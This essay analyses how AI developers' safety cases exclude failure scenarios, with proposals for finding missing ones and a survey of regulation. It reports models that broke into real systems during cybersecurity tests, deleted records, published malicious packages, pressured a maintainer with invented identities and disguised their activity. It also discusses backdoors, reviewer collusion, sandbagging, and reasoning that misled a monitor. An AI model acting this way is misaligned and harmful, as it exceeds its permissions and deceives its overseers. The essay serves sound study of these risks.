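According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also relies on Claim 7 when it limits its discussion of irreversible harms to self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployments. If there is another route to irreversible harm, the company might discover the gap only when it was too late to correct it.

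Claim 8 covers misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, for example by slipping poisoned data into training. Anthropic rates this risk low because it would be hard to insert a capable backdoor and get it past the company's checks, and because few people would want to cause a catastrophe that would also hurt them.

Mowshowitz doubts both reasons, though he declines to publicly discuss his worry about the first. On the second, he points out that someone can intend the misalignment without intending the disaster. Suppose an engineer secretly trains the payroll agent to obey a password so that he can raise his own salary. He doesn't want to bankrupt the company's customers, but anyone who learns the password could. Self-interest would deter few people from creating a flaw if they hadn't foreseen its worst consequences.

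Anthropic concludes from Claim 8 that it can reasonably confine its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally. But it rated the risk of engineered misalignment "low", which is higher than the "very low" it thought its arguments about the listed pathways could support. If "low" meant one in 500 and "very low" meant one in 5,000, engineered misalignment would account for about 91% of the two risks combined, and six of the eight claims would concern the remaining 9%. Confining the analysis would still be reasonable if a security team had examined deliberate tampering in comparable detail, because tampering calls for different expertise.

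### What eight pathways reveal about a ninth

Mowshowitz accepts the list as useful and necessary, but objects that Anthropic can't treat ruling out these eight pathways as ruling out everything else. He argues that the eight would count for much only if they were a "held out test set", meaning that Anthropic had not thought explicitly about how to handle them.

The term comes from machine learning. Researchers hold out some of their data when they train a model, then use it to test how the model does on new cases, because the model's score on its training data would be misleadingly high. Anthropic designed its monitoring and arguments with its listed pathways in mind, so those pathways are more like training data. Good results on them may not carry over to a pathway that nobody prepared for.

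Suppose the risk without safeguards would be 1%, with 0.8% coming through listed pathways and 0.2% through unlisted ones. If safeguards reduce the listed part by 95%, to 0.04%, the total remaining risk depends mostly on how well they also reduce the unlisted part.

| Reduction in unlisted risk | Unlisted risk left | Total risk left | Unlisted share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 20% |
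| 80% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 71% |
| None | 0.20% | 0.24% | 83% |

In the last row, the listed pathways accounted for 80% of the original risk but account for only 17% of what remains. The more a developer reduces the risk from pathways it knows about, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from pathways it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's best reply would be that much of its evidence doesn't depend on the pathway. A model that can't hide its plans can't hide them on an unlisted pathway either, so Claim 1 still applies. Claims 3 and 4 apply less clearly, because Anthropic defines severe misalignment as the kind that could contribute to one of the eight listed pathways. Read strictly, they don't rule out misalignment that could do damage some other way. The evidence behind them is broader than their wording, since testers found no sign of dangerous goals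 across many situations and would probably have noticed goals that fitted none of the eight pathways. The true position is therefore somewhere in the middle rows of the table. Specific safeguards, such as a filter for poisoned training data, would help least with an unlisted pathway.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reject the premise of this worry. They think many people in AI safety assume that an endless list of risks will follow from rogue agents, and so treat such agents as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. This approach has an advantage over listing pathways, because a hospital that can withstand a cyberattack is safer whichever model attacks it and whatever the model's motive, including motives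 that no analyst thought of.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own record shows the weakness of relying on a list. They acknowledge that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, rather than after wide deployment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan had therefore missed a whole setting in which failures can occur, which is a larger gap than missing one scenario.

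They find the same events somewhat reassuring, because the rogue agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If new dangers usually appear first in a minor and easily noticed form, a developer can work from an incomplete list of pathways, because it will have time to add to it.

Mowshowitz thinks instead that a model that understands the consequences of being caught has a reason not to try a strategy until it might succeed. It could therefore become capable of sabotage some time before it attempted any, in which case small early attempts would never appear. The events of 2026 give some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but the agents involved were careless about getting caught. A patient model would not cause such incidents, so they can't show whether one exists.

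### Exclusion by definition

A scenario can also disappear from a risk report without anyone judging it unlikely. In February, Anthropic defined sabotage to include cases where a model alters the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". In August, it kept the example of altered research but dropped the quoted words. Mowshowitz reports that the threat model now explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic had already excluded something similar in its April update on Mythos Preview.

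Leaving mistakes out of the August definition lost less than it appears to, because the February analysis concentrated on whether the model had coherent dangerous goals, and evidence about goals reveals little about mistakes. The August wording describes more accurately what Anthropic had examined. But the risk from mistakes did not fall when the definition changed, and the CrowdStrike update showed how much damage one careless change can do. Anthropic would need to point to another document that assesses catastrophic mistakes by its models.

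The boundary is also hard to apply to a chain of events. Mowshowitz relays an example from Nate Soares in which an AI system carelessly launches other agents or trains a new model. The carelessness is an honest mistake, so the definition excludes it, but the resulting agents may be misaligned, which the definition covers. An analyst who counts the misaligned agents but never studies how often such carelessness happens could underestimate how likely those agents are.

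Misalignment that spreads during deployment causes a similar problem. Agents that share notes or keep long-term memories might pick up misaligned behavior from one another weeks after their developer assessed them. The eight pathways could still describe the harm, since an agent can plant a backdoor whether it acquired its goal before or after release. But an assessment that finds no misalignment before release is poor evidence that none will develop later. The developer would have to rely on monitoring to catch it, and Anthropic took three days to discover that one agent's note had stopped a whole group of agents from working.

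Outside evaluators narrow their questions too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* explicitly excludes the indirect undermining of human control. METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, which is a definite event that someone can look for. An agent might weaken human control without one, for example by giving managers slightly biased advice for months while doing only its assigned work. METR concluded that agents could not sustain a robust rogue deployment, but that conclusion does not cover such an agent. Because METR labels the exclusion, readers can at least see the gap and ask who else is studying it.

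### Ways to find missing scenarios

In structured hazard analysis, analysts work through a fixed set of questions instead of freely imagining what could go wrong. Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for example, draw a diagram of who controls what. For each instruction or approval, they ask what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or left it in force too long.

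At the payroll company, the reviewing model's approval is one such control. If analysts ask how giving an approval could be unsafe, they find the backdoor that the reviewer lets through. If they also ask how an approval could stay in force too long, they find a new pathway, in which the agent submits a harmless change, gets it approved, and edits the code before release. This requires no hidden goal or collusion, and the company can fix it by cancelling an approval whenever the code changes.

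The questions cover only what is on the diagram. OpenAI's engineers would have drawn their internal software service as a source of software, with no line between agents, but the agents used it to leave messages for one another. Analysts can partly guard against such omissions by asking what else an agent could do with each shared component.

Independent lists give some idea of how much is still missing. Suppose one team finds eight pathways and a second team, working separately, finds ten, of which five are also on the first list. The second team found five of the first team's eight. If it finds the same share of all pathways, there are about 16 in total:

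Estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (8 × 10) / 5 = 16

The teams have found 13 between them, so about three are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently, but two teams that have read the same papers will both list the well-known scenarios. If seven of their pathways matched for this reason, the estimate would fall to about 11, which is as many as the teams would have found between them. The list would then look complete even though both teams had missed the same pathways.

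A second team also needs to know how the company works. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's report. That is enough to find gaps in the reasoning, but a missing pathway may depend on details of the company's systems that the report omits. When a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring directly, they found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had found the worst weaknesses, though it had clearly missed others.

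A second list could also provide the held-out test that Mowshowitz wants. One group would write down pathways and keep them secret while another group designed the safeguards. The groups would then simulate those pathways to test the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped all of, say, 20 pathways, the developer could be 95% confident that they would stop at least 86% of pathways of that kind. Pathways that people can't invent or simulate may be harder to stop.

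Checklists of possible defeaters, the reasons a safety argument might fail, let a developer learn from other people's errors. For example, a developer might use one to check whether the argument covers training and evaluation as well as everyday use, which is the gap Kapoor and Narayanan found in their own work. Checklists take little effort and are good at catching oversights that someone has made before, but they can't include a failure that has never happened to anyone. A developer that treats a completed checklist as proof may stop looking for other defeaters too soon.

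Incident data can reveal scenarios that nobody would have thought of. It also allows a rough estimate of how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. If a company has recorded 40 incidents of 12 kinds, and six of those kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 6/40, or 15%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The reasoning is that if many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably many others that have not occurred yet. The estimate assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which could quickly stop being true with a more capable model, and it covers only the incidents that somebody noticed.

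Even a company that is looking for such incidents can have difficulty noticing them. In August 2026, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in by its models during cybersecurity tests. It had happened seven months earlier. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

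That search was thorough for one kind of event, but it offers less reassurance about harm that involves no internet access, because the first scan would have discarded those transcripts before Claude saw them. The four incidents also all occurred in tests from one outside partner, where a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet. Because they had much the same cause, they count as little more than one observation about what kinds of failure are possible.

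Ordinary monitoring has the same limitation if it checks only for expected problems. Anthropic's internal monitors check for deception, deliberate sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid monitoring, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for behaviour the monitor can't explain. He also objects that Anthropic does not monitor steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. He would check a random sample of everything.

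Random checks are the fairest test of a list of pathways because nobody has to guess where the missing scenario will be, but they are slow. If an unknown kind of misbehaviour occurred in one of every 10,000 records, and people read 50 randomly chosen records a week, they would have about a 23% chance of seeing even one example in a year, and would still have to recognise it. An AI monitor could read far more records, but it would have to flag the behaviour as strange without being told what to look for.

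## Who draws the line and who can challenge it

If somebody finds a ninth sabotage pathway, Anthropic decides whether its next risk report will cover it. Other developers also write their own criteria for choosing threats, assess their own models, and can change the criteria later. Nuclear operators write their own safety cases too, but a regulator publishes the frequencies that determine the design basis and can withhold a licence.

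A developer can exclude a scenario by changing its criteria, without claiming that the scenario has become less likely. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons before the August 2026 report. The biological threshold now concerns only whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He accepts this as the main scenario but worries about looking only at it.

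He also expects companies to treat their thresholds loosely. He thinks a company would rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would act on an obviously dangerous model even if that model had technically crossed no threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since a rule that nobody could relax would have to be weak from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to break it.

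### Checks inside the company

Anthropic has an unusual internal check called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned share sale, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, on terms it had agreed with Anthropic.

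The founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which Mowshowitz considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who doubted the exclusion of a failure scenario could replace directors, but that would be a drastic response to one dispute. Requesting a review would be easier and would give them the technical advice they need to judge it.

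Employees can challenge the reports too. In February, Anthropic showed the text it had redacted from its public sabotage report to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical staff more broadly. These employees can check evidence that outsiders can't see, though they work for the company whose argument they are checking.

In August, Anthropic also included a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Claude shared his concern that a developer which knows what it will measure may train its models to do well on that measure. Readers can check such a criticism regardless of who makes it. Claude's lack of objection to some other point would be much weaker evidence that the point is sound, because Claude belongs to the same family as the models under assessment.

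### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have found errors that Anthropic missed. In February, the company used a staff survey to support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's review did not appear until May, when the model had been in use for months.

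Reviewers have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

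A developer without a veto can still prevent readers from checking a review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

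*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. They may be, but readers still have to take METR's word for the result.

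Politicians have even less access. In a follow-up letter about the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. One was whether anybody had warned Anthropic that such an incident could happen. The answer would help show whether the company had overlooked the scenario or had considered it and left it out. Unlike a letter, a congressional subpoena can compel an answer. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena METR's full assessment.

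### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks. The law can therefore bring a threat back into scope after a developer has excluded it, as it did with manipulation at OpenAI.

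The Code names deception and power-seeking as possible sources of loss of control, though it doesn't use the word "scheming". It also lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that signatories should consider. The signatory still writes the scenarios for each risk and proposes how much risk is acceptable. It could therefore leave out the scenario in which a reviewing model colludes with the agent it reviews, even while addressing loss of control as the Code requires.

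The developer first judges what is reasonably foreseeable, and the European Commission can dispute that judgement. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the EU AI Act's timetable gave it the power to fine developers from August 2026. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a suspected risk. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice but still has to comply with the Act.

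California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

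- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 includes loss of control, and it also requires frameworks to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. The law comes closest to addressing scheming in its rules on reporting incidents. These cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

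The payroll backdoor would fall outside the definition because a $200 million theft is too small. Sandbagging on safety research might also fall outside it, because its effects could build up over years without producing a single incident of the required size.

SB 53 sets no probability threshold for what counts as "foreseeable". The developer decides first, but the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a court could then have to interpret the word. Proving that a company broke its own published framework would usually be easier than proving that it failed to foresee something, so a developer that promises less in its framework faces less legal risk.

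New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's definition, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided whether a risk was acceptable, regardless of how the developer had classified it. The amended Act relies mainly on disclosure instead.

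### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

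Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

Professional auditors have objected that nobody checks auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them with poor work. Both pieces come from firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

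Even a strict audit may not examine which scenarios a safety case includes. An auditor could confirm that a second model reviews every change to the payroll code, as the company's rules require, without asking whether that model might collude with the one making the changes. To cover this, the January standards would have to require auditors to examine the list of scenarios as well as the controls.

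### Who should decide

Developers are the best informed about which scenarios are plausible. They can study models months before outsiders know they exist, and they know which systems an agent can reach. They can also add a scenario to their list the day after discovering it, whereas a legislature might take years. But they profit from releasing models, and each scenario they include may require safeguards or delay a release.

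Their knowledge also has gaps. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had previously identified a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards.

A regulator would not profit from a release and could apply one standard to every company, so a cautious developer would not lose customers to a careless one. The main objection is that regulators know too little to write a good standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the shared understanding needed for standards does not yet exist. Companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. If a regulator fixed a list of scenarios now, it might keep omitting the ones that people overlooked in 2026.

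This is a better argument against a detailed list than against regulation in general. A regulator could require every developer to publish the scenarios it excluded, with reasons, before anybody knew how to set a numerical limit. That requirement would also produce comparable records, which a regulator would need to set a limit later.

Independent reviewers might have a developer's access while staying as detached from the company as a regulator. Cotra, who works at METR, wants them to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, instead of only checking a company's safety case. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the reviewers' work. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but would benefit much less from faster development than employees would, so she expects them to balance speed and safety differently.

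The main objection to relying on reviewers is that they depend on the developer, which decides whom to invite and can redact what they write. After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR said that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Reviewers also have no power to stop a release. A law could solve part of this problem by guaranteeing reviewers access and letting a regulator read the passages the developer redacted. This would protect trade secrets without leaving the developer as the only judge of what to withhold.

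### Greenblatt's doubts about high-assurance safety cases

These proposals assume that a developer can produce a convincing case when somebody demands one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued in early 2025 that this was unlikely for the most dangerous systems. He meant "high-assurance" cases, which would show that a company's activities create very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing one if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed the best human experts.

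One obstacle is security, since the company would have to show that the most capable states could not steal the model. Another is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his estimate of the probability of scheming to around 3%. The company would then still have to argue that the risk was about thirteen times lower, for instance by showing that its safeguards would hold against a scheming model. He thought there was about a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost it could bear.

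He also doubted that lacking such a case would make a company stop development. A pause might last years, and the company might lose its place among the leaders. He thought that a relatively responsible company probably shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that others create.

The figures are personal estimates, and Greenblatt chose the 0.25% limit. He thought a case for a 5% limit was more achievable but expected it to have little effect on what companies did. His argument also assumes that governments won't force a pause and that companies won't agree to one. The White House accord shows that companies will at least make joint commitments, but it doesn't require them to stop if they lack a convincing safety case. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own, which fits Greenblatt's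 prediction.

If Greenblatt is right, a demand for very high assurance could encourage developers to exclude more failure scenarios. A company that can't show that scheming is improbable, and won't stop development, can still produce a tidy safety case by narrowing the definition of harm or the period the case covers. He therefore prefers work that could produce clear evidence of danger, or show which safeguards work best, over tests useful only for a safety case.

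### The dispute over automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which illustrates these roles, can be met in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, as Zinner explains, is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline pace. The baseline reflects both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

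In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration in 2025, though it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

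METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. It read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe a figure that was almost exactly two and very uncertain. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Google DeepMind treats a model as having reached its stealth level when the company "cannot rule out" the danger. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's own private estimate would probably have been enough to cross the threshold in August.

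METR's wider assessment covered progress up to October. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. That would fall short if AI had to cause the whole doubling, but Anthropic's threshold requires it to cause only a substantial part.

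Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's report, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the choice of baseline leaves room for doubt. METR's main benchmark analysis found a pace 1.9 times the earlier average. If Anthropic's fastest sustained period without much AI help was 10% faster than that average, the factor measured against that period is about 1.7.

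Anthropic changed its position within days. In a filing on 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

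Anthropic based its November statement on expectations about later models, so the statement doesn't prove that METR was right about July. Those expectations are harder to check than the August figures because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so the public learned of the decision from a document written for investors.

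Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical development activity and using AI to watch staff and AI systems for threats. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. METR could publish its doubts about July, but it had no power to decide that the threshold had been met or to make Anthropic carry out those plans.

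## What happens when an excluded scenario occurs

When a scenario excluded from a safety case occurs, the developer has to decide whether its reasons for the exclusion still hold. The damage depends partly on the developer's preparations for unexpected events. Nuclear regulators reconsidered both the reasons for exclusions and these preparations after Fukushima. AI developers had to do the same in the summer of 2026, when they learned that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

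### Five incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model tries to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a secret. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

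A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had assumed they were sealed, and its prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking in released versions because it wanted to measure their full ability, which was safe only if the environments contained the models.

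| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Noticed the signs, then argued itself back into believing in a simulation |
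| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the first three incidents, which dated from April, and seven to find the fourth, which dated from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic monitored some risky tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

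AISI, by contrast, had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its *Incident Report* says it wanted test agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

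The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they ended every run within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had not built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

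Anthropic had left the danger out because it overlooked the open connection. AISI knew about its connection and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Listing scenarios again might have helped Anthropic, but AISI needed a reason to reopen its earlier decision.

### From operational failure to misalignment

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic largely withdrew this reading. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and pursued a narrow task recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the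 model said.

Anthropic gathered part of the evidence by restarting Mythos 5 at points in the original record and changing what it saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the signs that the internet was real were unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

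How much of the safety case has to change depends on which explanation is right. Closing the open connection restores the original argument if that was the only cause, but if the model tends to explain away limits, other environments may have the same problem. Anthropic's later tests support the broader concern. In simulated software jobs unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 probed the boundary of its environment about 60% of the time, though the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

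Anthropic also checked whether a monitor meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage would have noticed the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Mythos 5 therefore did not need strong covert capabilities to get past this monitor. This weakens the August risk report's argument that people would probably notice at least one of several harmful attempts. However, Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

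Anthropic does not regard its incidents as a new kind of misalignment. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. That conclusion covers only the four incidents it found itself. In AISI's tests, an agent disguised its activity and left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but stresses that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere.

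### Anthropic's changes of rating

Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July, but the company considered incidents disclosed after that date when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty. Claude's review of the report disclosed that senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

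Ord and colleagues' reasoning about flawed arguments allows someone to stand by an argument while rejecting the rating it supports. Suppose the risk is one in 10,000 if the argument is sound and one in 100 if it is flawed. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the total risk is about one in 5,000. If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 5%, the total rises to about one in 1,700, even though nobody has found a mistake in the argument.

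In the same report, Anthropic changed a rating it had already published. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests.

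Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent in that period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic set aside work by its own teams and deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Its staff read the remaining 62 conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

Anthropic raised the February rating from "very low" to "low" because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to rud.is, the change applies to chemical and biological weapons of known types. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have other gaps of this kind. A developer can therefore learn that an exclusion was unjustified even if no one has exploited the gap.

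The same reasoning could apply to the February sabotage rating. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, but Anthropic did not yet know this when it rated the model's sabotage risk "very low" the next month.

### Whether limited harm should move a scenario inside the line

The five incidents did far less damage than the catastrophes that risk reports cover. A developer could reasonably argue that the incidents show its safety case working, or at least reveal little about worse events. The models had been told to attack computers, in tests that ran without safeguards that customers' models have. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Fixing the cause of an incident also makes a repeat less likely, so the remaining risk may be lower than the incident suggests. A safety team that reorganises its work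 after every mishap may also focus on preventing a repeat and neglect worse failures.

However, the harm may have been small only by luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from different points in the record, the model continued the attack in most runs. In AISI's incident, a less careful maintainer might have accepted the malicious code. If developers wait for serious harm before changing their assumptions, they ignore the evidence from incidents that did little harm.

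Even a harmless event can be strong evidence about how often such events happen. Suppose the payroll company's engineers are 95% sure that their agent would break out of its environment only once in 1,000 years, and think there is a 5% chance that it would do so about once a year. If it breaks out during the first year, they should become about 97% sure that the higher rate is correct. The amount of harm the agent does after breaking out doesn't affect this calculation.

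The developer can resolve much of this disagreement by comparing the incident with the reason it gave for excluding the scenario. If the reason was that the environment is sealed, one escape refutes it, however little damage follows. If the reason was that people would catch misbehaviour before it did much harm, a minor incident is consistent with the argument if people catch it at once, but not if it goes unnoticed for seven months.

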